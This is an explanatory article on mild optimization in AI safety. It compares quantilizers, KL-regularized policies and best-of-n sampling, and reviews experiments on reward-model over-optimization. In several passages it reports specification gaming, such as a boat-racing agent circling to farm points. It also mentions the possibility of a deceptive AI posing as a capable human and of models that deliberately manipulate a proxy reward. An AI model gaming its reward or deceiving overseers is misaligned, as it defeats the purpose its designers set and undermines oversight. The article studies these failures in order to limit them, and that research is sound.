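# How useful mildly optimizing AI agents can be, and what their restraint costs

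## Agents that stay close to a base distribution

Mild optimization is an approach to AI safety that deliberately limits how hard an agent searches for high scores as it pursues a goal. An ordinary optimizer takes the available action that scores best. A mildly optimizing agent starts from a *base distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible action, and departs from those probabilities only by a limited amount. The base distribution is often a model of what humans would do in the agent's place. The reasoning is that an agent that mostly acts as people do should rarely choose a catastrophic plan that hardly anyone would try.

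Two designs dominate the discussion. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015 in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top few percent. The *KL-regularized policy* comes from machine-learning practice, where developers use it to fine-tune language models. Its objective rewards high scores and penalizes drift from the base distribution.

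Both designs have the same difficulty. An agent barred from actions that its base distribution would hardly ever produce will seldom cause an extraordinary disaster, but it may also be unable to do anything else extraordinary, such as make a discovery that human scientists would have missed.

### Why hard optimization of a proxy is dangerous

Designers can rarely write down everything they want (the *true reward*), so the score they give the agent (the *proxy reward*) leaves things out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It maximized its score by travelling in a small circle and hitting a single boost over and over, and it did not complete the race. Among ordinary ways of playing, a higher score presumably goes with better racing, but the search for the highest score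 led the agent to play in a way that was not ordinary.

In a game the result is only silly, but the stakes can be higher. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it crashes the market.

An imperfect proxy need not lead to an outcome this bad, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof of when it won't. A *policy* is a rule that sets how likely the agent is to take each action. If the proxy reward is within some small error ε of the true reward for every policy open to the agent, then the policy with the highest proxy reward falls short of the best achievable true reward by at most 2ε. This is because the proxy can overrate that policy by at most ε and underrate the best policy by at most ε. The condition is hard to ensure because designers check a proxy on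 the cases they have, and an error that looks small there may be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches. Experimenters have since measured the result, called *over-optimization*, in which a higher proxy reward goes with a lower true reward.

Mild optimization requires less trust in the proxy. Designers may have reason to trust it on average over people's usual behavior, even if they cannot trust it everywhere, so they keep the agent close to that behavior.

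### The quantilizer and its cost bound

One example is an AI research assistant that proposes the next experiment to a battery laboratory. Its base distribution is what competent human researchers would propose in the same position, which is mostly variations on recent work and occasionally something unusual. Its proxy reward is the predicted gain in the energy that a test cell stores over its first ten charges. The true reward also depends on whether the battery would be usable and whether the experiment is safe.

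Suppose there are only ten possible experiments. Human researchers most often propose experiment F, which tests another version of the laboratory's usual additive. Experiment A charges the cells far above their rated voltage. This immediately raises the stored energy, so A gets the highest proxy reward, but it can also set the cells on fire. Human researchers would propose A one time in a hundred.

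A quantilizer has a single parameter, q, the fraction of the base distribution from which it samples. It ranks actions by proxy reward and selects from the top down until their total base probability is q. It then samples from the selected actions in proportion to their base probabilities. Because q is a fraction of probability, the top fifth of ten experiments need not be two experiments. Suppose q = 0.2 and the top three experiments, A, B and C, have a total base probability of 0.15. Adding experiment D would bring the total to 0.25, so the quantilizer includes only half of D's probability. It then divides each experiment's included probability by 0.2 so that the probabilities add up to one.

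| Experiment | Base probability | Proxy reward | Quantilizer's probability (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.04 | 8 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 7 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.10 | 6 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.15 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 0.20 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 0.15 | 3 | 0 |
| H | 0.10 | 2 | 0 |
| I | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| J | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The expected proxy reward rises from 4.0 under the base distribution to 7.1. A maximizer would get 10, by proposing A every time.

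Suppose running A costs the laboratory 50 points of true reward, in the same units as the proxy, and the other experiments do no harm. The expected cost is 0.5 under the base distribution, 2.5 for the quantilizer and 50 for the maximizer. Taylor's central result is that, whatever the costs are, as long as none is negative, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This is because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so no action's share of the expected cost can grow by more than that factor. For stronger settings, MIRI gives limits of 10 times the cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. In the battery example, the quantilizer's expected cost is exactly at the limit, five times that of the base distribution, because all of the harm lies in the top fifth. If the harm had been in F instead, the quantilizer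 would have avoided it.

This holds even if nobody knows that A is the dangerous experiment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even though the person picking can't be sure about any particular apple. Someone who picks whatever scores highest on a flawed test might end up choosing only among bad ones.

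No agent can collect more proxy reward than the quantilizer while keeping the same guarantee. If an agent made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, all of the hidden harm might come from that action, and the guarantee would fail. An agent must therefore respect this cap on every action to keep the guarantee. The quantilizer collects the most proxy reward possible under the cap because it raises the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to the cap and leaves the rest at zero.

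Taylor described this as a formal version of *satisficing*, or settling for an action that is good enough. Plain satisficing has a loophole, since building a maximizer to do the job may well be good enough. A quantilizer avoids doing this, or seizing control of resources, to the extent that such actions are very improbable under its base distribution.

The guarantee has substantial conditions. It limits expected harm only to a multiple of the harm in the base distribution, so it offers little protection if the base distribution is itself dangerous. It also assumes that the part of the true reward missing from the proxy can improve outcomes by only a limited amount. Carey shows that if the missing part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee, and no quantilizer with q below 1 does. Ordinary human actions might combine large hidden harms with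 large hidden benefits that offset them, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits.

Repetition is also a problem because the increases in probability multiply. A research assistant that quantilizes each of ten successive proposals at q = 0.2 can make a particular sequence of ten experiments 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) times as likely as under the base distribution. If the danger lies in the combination of experiments, limiting each step to a fivefold increase offers little protection.

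### The KL-regularized policy

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a policy has moved from the base distribution. Write P(a) for the base probability of an action a, and π(a) for its probability under the new policy. Then

KL = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / P(a) ),

which is the average, over the actions that the new policy takes, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. The unit is the nat (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A quantilizer's divergence is at most ln(1/q), and exactly that when the cut-off falls cleanly between two actions. For the battery example the limit is 1.61 nats, and the actual figure is 1.44 because of the split in experiment D.

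A KL-regularized policy is the one that maximizes

expected reward − β · KL,

where β (beta) is the price per nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe β as setting how much reward it takes to justify a given distance from the starting model. They are writing about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the recipe by which developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer, and then fine-tune a language model to score well on it. The base distribution here is the language model before fine-tuning, also known as the reference policy. Without the penalty, they point out, the best policy puts all of its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and they argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect.

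With the penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) = P(a) · exp( r(a) / β ) / Z.

The formula above multiplies each action's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r(a), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the short proof that this policy maximizes the objective. For any policy, the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the policy's divergence from the formula. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when the policy matches the formula.

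The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base distribution as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses this reading to explain that with a large β, and so a strong penalty, the reward only modestly updates the original model. In the battery laboratory with β = 2, every two extra points of proxy reward multiply an experiment's odds by e, about 2.7. The probability of experiment J, at the bottom of the list, falls from 5% to 0.4%, while that of experiment A rises from 1% to 11%.

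### How q and beta compare

The parameters q and β both set how strongly the agent optimizes, from imitation to maximization. At q = 1, or with β very large, the agent reproduces the base distribution. As q or β approaches zero, it takes the highest-scoring action that has any base probability. Between these extremes, each design reweights the base distribution by a factor that depends only on the proxy reward. The quantilizer's factor is zero below the cut-off and 1/q above it, while the KL-regularized policy's factor grows exponentially with the proxy reward. Neither design can take an action that has zero probability under the base distribution.

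The shape of that factor matters a good deal for safety. A quantilizer caps the probability ratio of every action. The KL penalty charges for divergence on average, and a policy can keep its average low while making a few actions enormously more likely. Here is the battery laboratory under five policies, with the true reward equal to the proxy reward minus the cost of fires:

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Chance of A | KL divergence (nats) | Expected true reward |
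|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 4.0 | 1% | 0 | 3.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 7.1 | 5% | 1.44 | 4.6 |
| KL-regularized, β = 2 | 6.3 | 11% | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| KL-regularized, β = 1 | 8.2 | 42% | 1.96 | −12.7 |
| Maximizer | 10 | 100% | 4.61 | −40 |

With β = 2, the policy has a much lower KL divergence from the base distribution than the quantilizer does, yet it proposes the dangerous experiment twice as often. The numbers favour the quantilizer because the one harmful experiment also has the highest score, but that is the situation that makes people worry about proxies.

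The gap is wider for rarer dangers. If the base distribution gives a dangerous action a one-in-a-million chance, a policy that raises it to one in a hundred and otherwise keeps the base proportions has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the base. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 could raise the chance of the same action to at most five in a million.

Developers train with KL penalties, while the quantilizer remains largely theoretical. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant describes how to train one as an open problem. The crude method is to draw about 1/q samples from the base distribution and return the best, but this only approximates a quantilizer and requires many samples when q is small.

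### What the limit leaves within reach

Nobody can write down the distribution of competent human proposals. As a substitute, Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests training a language model on human text and prompting it to continue as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. For the research assistant, this would be a model trained on the battery literature that writes what a sensible chemist would propose next. The substitute is imperfect because the model may sometimes continue as a person who mistakenly thinks he is good.

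Jermyn argues that a model that draws one sample from such a distribution is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because the base distribution gives both outcomes a low probability. Prompting for an extremely capable person raises the output to the best human level, with some increase in risk. Taking the best of many samples raises it further, to the level of a brilliant biologist on the best day of her life, but could also turn up a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist.

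A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and its expected cost is bounded by the same factor. Suppose human researchers would propose the decisive battery experiment one time in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could propose it one time in ten, with an expected cost at most 100 times theirs. If they would propose it only one time in a billion, a quantilizer would need a q of one in a hundred million to have the same one-in-ten chance, and its expected cost could be up to a hundred million times theirs. *Embedded Agency* says that increasing the strength of optimization seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, until a failure that may come suddenly.

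Jermyn is pessimistic about quantilizers. The optimization that a quantilizer adds to its base distribution, in bits, is the logarithm of 1/q, while the harm it permits grows in proportion to 1/q, so ten extra bits of selection loosen the bound about a thousandfold. On this view, a developer who wants more capability would do better to train a bigger model for longer. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than an agent with no base distribution, rather than to make a human-imitating model safer, and that they suit cases where the base distribution is safe and the task does not need very hard filtering. In the battery laboratory, the amount of filtering needed depends on how rare good experiments are among those that people would propose.

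## How much a fixed divergence budget can buy

A *divergence budget* is a cap of K nats on the total KL divergence of a policy from its base distribution. The cap limits both how far the policy can raise its average reward and how likely it can make an output that the base distribution rarely produces. Both limits matter for research, since a laboratory gains from better experiments on average but might gain far more from one experiment that people would hardly ever propose. These calculations treat whatever score the agent optimizes as the reward, so they give the true reward only if that proxy is accurate.

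### The ceiling on average reward

Suppose that scores under the base distribution follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. No policy with a budget of K nats can then raise the average score by more than

σ√(2K).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof, which works as follows. Expected reward minus β · KL can never exceed β ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base distribution. For Gaussian scores, β ln Z = μ + σ²/(2β). A policy within the budget pays a penalty of at most βK, so

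average gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β).

This holds for every positive β, so the tightest bound comes from the β that minimizes the right-hand side. That β is σ/√(2K), where the two terms are equal and their sum is σ√(2K).

A KL-regularized policy reaches this ceiling exactly. Multiplying a Gaussian reward distribution by exp(r/β) raises its mean by σ²/β without changing its shape, and the resulting divergence is σ²/(2β²) nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence gains a little less, because it can't multiply the probability of even the best actions by more than 1/q.

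| q | KL divergence, ln(1/q) (nats) | Quantilizer's gain (standard deviations) | Ceiling, √(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.75 | 2.15 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.67 | 3.03 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 4.95 | 5.26 |
| One in a billion | 20.7 | 6.16 | 6.44 |

Returns diminish quickly as the divergence budget grows. Suppose that researchers' proposals increase the energy a battery stores by 2% on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would average 4.7%. Lowering q to one in a million would raise the average to about 7%, but would permit ten thousand times as much expected harm.

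Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the same ceiling applies to any score whose tails thin out at least as fast as a Gaussian's. He points out that a better training algorithm cannot exceed this ceiling, because the ceiling depends only on how rewards are spread under the base distribution. A developer who wants a higher ceiling needs a base model that produces very good outputs more often. If the tails thin out more slowly, roughly exponentially, the ceiling gains an extra term proportional to K. For an exactly exponential score, a quantilizer with q of one in a million gains 13.8 standard deviations, compared with 4.95 for a Gaussian score.

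*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the exact gain of a KL-regularized policy without assumptions about tails. KL divergence depends on direction, and the gain is β times the sum of the divergences in both directions between the policy and its base distribution. In the battery laboratory with β = 2, the divergences are 0.57 and 0.59 nats, and twice their sum is 2.3, which matches the rise in proxy reward from 4.0 to 6.3. The paper presents this result as disproving the square-root rule, but for Gaussian scores the two divergences are equal and the exact formula reduces to σ√(2K).

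A second, more practical version of the formula expresses the gain as a covariance under the base model, so a developer can estimate it before training by sampling outputs from the base model and scoring them. But the estimate reflects only outputs that appear in the sample, so a developer would learn little from a million samples about an idea that the model would produce one time in a billion.

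*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a ceiling of R√(K/2) on the gain in a score that runs from 0 to R, where K is the divergence in nats. On a scale from 0 to 10, half a nat allows a gain of at most 5. At 2 nats the ceiling is 10, the whole scale, so it no longer rules anything out.

A developer may also have too little data to make use of a large budget. If the proxy comes from M comparisons between pairs of responses, Aouad and his co-authors show that the average gain in true reward is at most

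σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the agent has no information about any others. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3, so a budget above 13.3 nats does not raise the ceiling any further.

Their model assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, but real reward models generalize. Even so, when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, the best true reward they could reach, as measured by a larger reward model, grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, ln M fit almost as well.

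### When a few outputs are worth far more than the rest

Research may well have extraordinary winners, unlike Gaussian scores. A standard model for scores with such winners is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a score x is proportional to x^(−a). The number a is the *tail index*, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. With a = 2, raising the score threshold about threefold leaves one tenth as many outputs above it.

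If scores follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a greater than 1, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q multiplies the average score by q^(−1/a), which is ten for q = 0.01 and a = 2. This is because the top fraction q begins at q^(−1/a) times the lowest possible score, and the average of all scores above a threshold is always a/(a − 1) times that threshold.

The table below gives this factor for two values of a and for a lognormal score, whose logarithm is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.

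| q | Lognormal | Pareto, a = 3 | Pareto, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 18 | 10 | 32 |
| One in a million | 87 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 290 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

With q set to one in a million, a quantilizer might improve batteries by 7% instead of 2%, or it might find a proposal a thousand times as valuable as the average one. The difference depends only on the tail of the base distribution.

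Unlike a quantilizer's cap, a KL budget puts no ceiling on the average when tails are heavy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution, any target average and any budget above zero, some policy within the budget exceeds the target. A distribution is heavy-tailed in this sense if its tail thins out more slowly than any exponential, as with the Pareto and the lognormal. If the tails are light, a finite budget does limit the average.

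For example, suppose scores follow a Pareto distribution with a = 2 and a minimum of 1, so their average is 2. Scores above a million then have a base probability of one in a trillion. A policy could raise that probability to one in 20,000 while keeping the relative probabilities the same among scores above a million and among the rest. Its divergence would be less than a thousandth of a nat, yet its average score would be about 102. A quantilizer would need a q of about 1/2,600, which is a divergence of 7.9 nats, to reach the same average. The policy behaves exactly like the base distribution 19,999 times out of 20,000, so a laboratory that ran it for a year would probably notice no difference.

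A high proxy reward might also come without any gain in true reward. Kwa and his co-authors treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. If the error has heavy tails and the true reward has light ones, a policy can get a very high proxy reward while its true reward stays at the level of the base distribution. If both have light tails and are independent, weakening the divergence penalty raises the true reward, without limit if the true reward has no maximum. Kwa and his co-authors doubt that independence holds in practice.

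Their measurements are somewhat reassuring about the reward models of the time. They used a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly Gaussian. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. We can also infer little about research from this result, because a score that predicts which response people will prefer doesn't necessarily rise with the value of a discovery.

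For a research assistant, the relevant distribution is the true value of what competent people would propose in a given position. This is hard to observe because researchers never carry out most of their ideas. Citation counts are an imperfect proxy. They are very unequal, which suggests a heavy tail, but they measure attention as well as value, and they mix researchers with different skills, budgets and fields. The mixture could have a much heavier tail than the proposals open to any one laboratory. There are also physical limits. For example, chemistry restricts how much energy a battery cell can hold, although the uses of a better cell are harder to bound.

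More data of this kind would not settle what a very small q can achieve. At q = 0.01, the lognormal score and the Pareto score with a = 2 give almost the same factor, 9.2 and 10. At one in a million they give 87 and 1,000. A record of a few thousand proposals could fit both curves, so any estimate for the smaller q is an extrapolation. I would therefore treat

 a forecast of thousandfold gains with caution.

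### How likely a rare output can become

If the laboratory wants one particular breakthrough, average reward is a poor guide, and what matters is how probable the agent can make that breakthrough. A quantilizer can raise an output's probability from p in the base distribution to at most p/q.

For a KL budget, suppose the policy should produce the wanted output with probability s. The cheapest way is to raise the total probability of that output to s and keep the base proportions among everything else. This has a divergence of

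s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)),

and any other policy with the same s has at least as much. The expression is never less than s ln(1/p) − ln 2, so a budget of K nats allows

s ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

For a one-in-a-trillion output, ln(1/p) is 27.6, so a budget of 10 nats can raise the output's probability to 10.7/27.6, or roughly 39%. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of about 1/22,000 and can raise the probability only to one in 45 million. The table compares the two designs for several target probabilities.

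| Target probability of a one-in-a-trillion output | Smallest KL divergence of any policy (nats) | Quantilizer's ln(1/q) (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 20.7 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 23.0 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 25.3 |
| 39% | 10 | 26.7 |
| 50% | 13.1 | 26.9 |
| 99% | 27.3 | 27.6 |

As with rare dangers, the gap arises because KL divergence is an average. The policy uses about 27 nats when it produces the output and very little otherwise. To produce the output 50% of the time, a quantilizer needs a q of one in 500 billion, which weakens its guarantee on expected harm by a factor of 500 billion.

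A budget permits such a policy but does not guarantee that the agent will adopt it. A KL-regularized agent would adopt it if the rare output scored about 27β higher than the alternatives, since each β of extra reward multiplies the output's odds by e. The agent would also have to find the output, which is difficult if it learns from its own samples and the output appears once in a trillion of them.

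A language model writes text one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The total divergence of a text is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a divergence of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens.

What counts as the output also matters. Kwa and colleagues used a search algorithm to find a string of tokens that Starling scored highly. Llama 7B-chat would write that exact string with a probability of about one in 10^582. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. A scientific idea is much more probable than any single string that expresses it, because p for the idea is the total probability of all the ways to express it.

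### Quantilizers and optimizers with few bits of output

A quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) applies n bits of selection. By one argument, it should therefore perform about as well, on any goal, as a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits. The argument represents each strategy as a string of bits, such as a computer program, and gives reasons why neither agent should do much better than the other.

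Suppose the base distribution picks strings by something like coin flips, so that each strategy that fits in n bits has a probability of at least 2^(−(n+c)) for some fixed number c. A quantilizer with q = 2^(−(n+c)) will then return the best of these strategies or one at least as good, because the best strategy's own probability is enough to fill the top fraction q.

In the other direction, a short program can use a pseudo-random number generator to list strategies as if it were drawing them from the base distribution. About one entry in 2^n belongs to the top 2^(−n) fraction, so the first of these almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 2^n places. Its position therefore takes n bits and a few more to write down. The optimizer can output the listing program and this position as an instruction to run the strategy there. That strategy is a random draw from the top fraction, like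 the quantilizer's choice, so the best output of n + c bits is at least as good on average.

The argument depends on how strategies are encoded as bits. Something in the world must be able to run a program the optimizer outputs, and the base distribution must be simple enough for a short program to sample from it. The encoding must also mark where each strategy ends, or the mismatch between the two agents grows slowly with n. The constant c may also be large. An allowance of 100 bits is 69 nats, far more than any budget in the tables above.

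These assumptions fit random programs better than human behaviour. A model of human researchers may take billions of numbers to write down, so a short program could sample from it only if the program could access an existing copy. People also do not choose plans by flipping coins, and they might propose a short but malicious program far less often than one time in 2^n.

The comparison does show how little selection a moderate q involves. A q of one in a million is about 20 bits, less than three ordinary characters of text. How useful those bits are depends on the options. They are enough to pick one complete battery design from a million finished drafts, but only if the drafts include a good one.

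A quantilizer can be safer than an AI whose outputs are merely restricted, an approach AI safety researchers had already considered and generally found unsatisfactory, because its base distribution limits how likely harmful actions are. A perfect optimizer limited to 40 bits could send the most harmful 40-bit message there is. A quantilizer with q = 2^(−40) can make a harmful human proposal at most about a trillion times more likely. This limit offers substantial protection if people would make that proposal much less than once in a trillion times, and very little otherwise.

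## Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning compared by divergence

A policy can gain at most σ√(2K) from K nats, and a working method may gain less. Language model developers mostly rely on *best-of-n sampling*, which selects among the outputs of an unchanged model, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. In experiments, KL divergence tracks each method's progress well but is a poor measure for comparing the two.

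### How best-of-n sampling works

To produce one output, the developer draws n outputs from the base distribution, scores each with the proxy reward and keeps the one with the highest score. In the battery laboratory with n = 5, the developer asks for five proposals and runs the one with the highest predicted gain.

What this does to a particular output depends on its rank. Let u be the share of base outputs that score below it. If repeats and ties are rare enough to ignore, best-of-n multiplies the output's base probability by

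n · u^(n−1),

because any of the n draws could be this output, and the other n − 1 must all score lower. With n = 16, an output at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and one in the middle about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-n returns. Over those outputs, ln u averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. The last two columns below assume Gaussian scores.

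| n | KL by the formula (nats) | Win rate against the base model, n/(n+1) | Gain (standard deviations) | Ceiling, √(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 99.99% | 3.85 | 4.05 |

Best-of-n stays within 10% of the ceiling throughout. It also has a safety property that the KL figure does not reflect. An output can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The expected cost of best-of-n is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution, which is the same guarantee that a quantilizer with q = 1/n has.

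In the battery laboratory, best-of-5 proposes the dangerous experiment A 4.9% of the time, compared with 5% for the quantilizer with q = 0.2. Best-of-5 has a lower proxy reward than the quantilizer (6.6 against 7.1) and a smaller divergence (0.79 nats against 1.44). The KL-regularized policy with β = 2 gets a similar proxy reward with less divergence, but proposes A more than twice as often.

### Where the usual formula goes wrong

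Many papers have used ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound and can be far too high. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the policy returns the better output almost every time, and its divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising.

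The same thing happens in the battery laboratory. Best-of-1,000 proposes experiment A almost every time, and since A has a base probability of 1%, the divergence can't exceed ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

The formula overstates the divergence when draws repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This is usually negligible for long texts, because any exact wording is extremely improbable, but not for short factual answers. With the language model Gemma 9B and prompts such as a request for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at n of about 20. Published curves that rely on it therefore make best-of-n look somewhat worse than it is, and a developer who uses it to enforce a divergence budget is more cautious than necessary.

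The win rate in the table is the chance that the best-of-n output beats a fresh sample from the base model. Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, and n of them belong to best-of-n, which gives n/(n+1). This too is an upper bound, accurate only when ties are rare. In the two-output example, the win rate never exceeds 75%, because half of the fresh samples are the better output, which best-of-n can only tie, and a tie counts as half a win.

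A more serious limitation is that the same proxy reward is used both to select the output and to determine which output wins, so a 99.9% win rate doesn't measure how often a person would prefer the selected output. The win rate also ignores the size of each win. Between n = 100 and n = 1,000, it rises by less than one percentage point, while the selected output's average score rises by 0.7 standard deviations if scores are Gaussian.

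### Measuring the true reward as the proxy improves

Tracking the true reward requires many reliable judgments, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a *gold model*, a reward model of 6 billion parameters whose scores counted as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

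With d standing for √KL, two simple curves fitted the gain R in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and proxies. For best-of-n, the term a·d is the square-root law, and the other term is the true reward lost as the proxy becomes misleading. True reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

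Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, it predicted the new results well. Larger proxies made b smaller, so the decline came later and was less steep. More training data also generally helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large proxies did little better than chance.

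Independent Gaussian noise in the proxy would slow the rise in true reward but could not reverse it, so it cannot explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, where mild optimization is meant to limit the proxy's errors. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and optimization may then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

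### Why reinforcement learning uses more divergence

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain in true reward, and more to reach over-optimization. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting model, so its divergence grows only with ln n. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the model produced by the previous step, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

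Some of that divergence comes from changes that have no effect on the reward, such as a new preference between two equally good phrasings. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour greatly while adding little to the KL. For these reasons, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how strongly two methods optimize. When they plotted true reward against proxy reward instead, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher true reward.

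So the meaning of a budget in nats depends on the method. In best-of-n sampling, ten nats corresponds to choosing from about 60,000 drafts, which caps how much more likely any draft can become. In reinforcement learning, ten nats may represent much less selection, and there is no such cap.

In these experiments, true reward depended only on the divergence that training reached, whatever the size of the KL penalty. Adding the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping the training early. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the true reward. Gao and his co-authors warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, β controls how far a policy diverges but doesn't improve the true reward it earns at a given divergence.

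The experiments are four years old and cover one family of models and one collection of tasks. The gold model was built much like the proxies, so it may have shared errors with them that a human judge would have caught. Gao and colleagues also say their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy, which theirs could not.

The general shape of the curves has held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement learning curve also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Over-optimization evidently does not require an explicit proxy that someone could inspect.

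### How much data a larger budget needs

The constants a and b depend on how good the proxy is, and Gao's team found no clean rule for how they change with the amount of preference data. Based on their ceiling, Aouad and colleagues propose that the gain in true reward grows as √min{ln M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the budget in nats.

Their experiment follows the gold-model design with newer and larger models. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward (70 billion parameters), and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 600 responses and compared them in pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They tried values of n up to 8,192 (8.0 nats) and recorded the highest true reward that any n achieved.

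The table gives R², the share of the variation in those peaks that each type of curve explained, for both best-of-n and exponential reweighting. The accurate-label column covers all three proxy sizes, while the noisy-label column covers only the two smaller ones.

| True reward grows with | R², accurate labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.97–0.99 | 0.95–0.96 |
| √M | 0.72–0.80 | 0.73–0.78 |
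| M | 0.48–0.57 | 0.50–0.54 |

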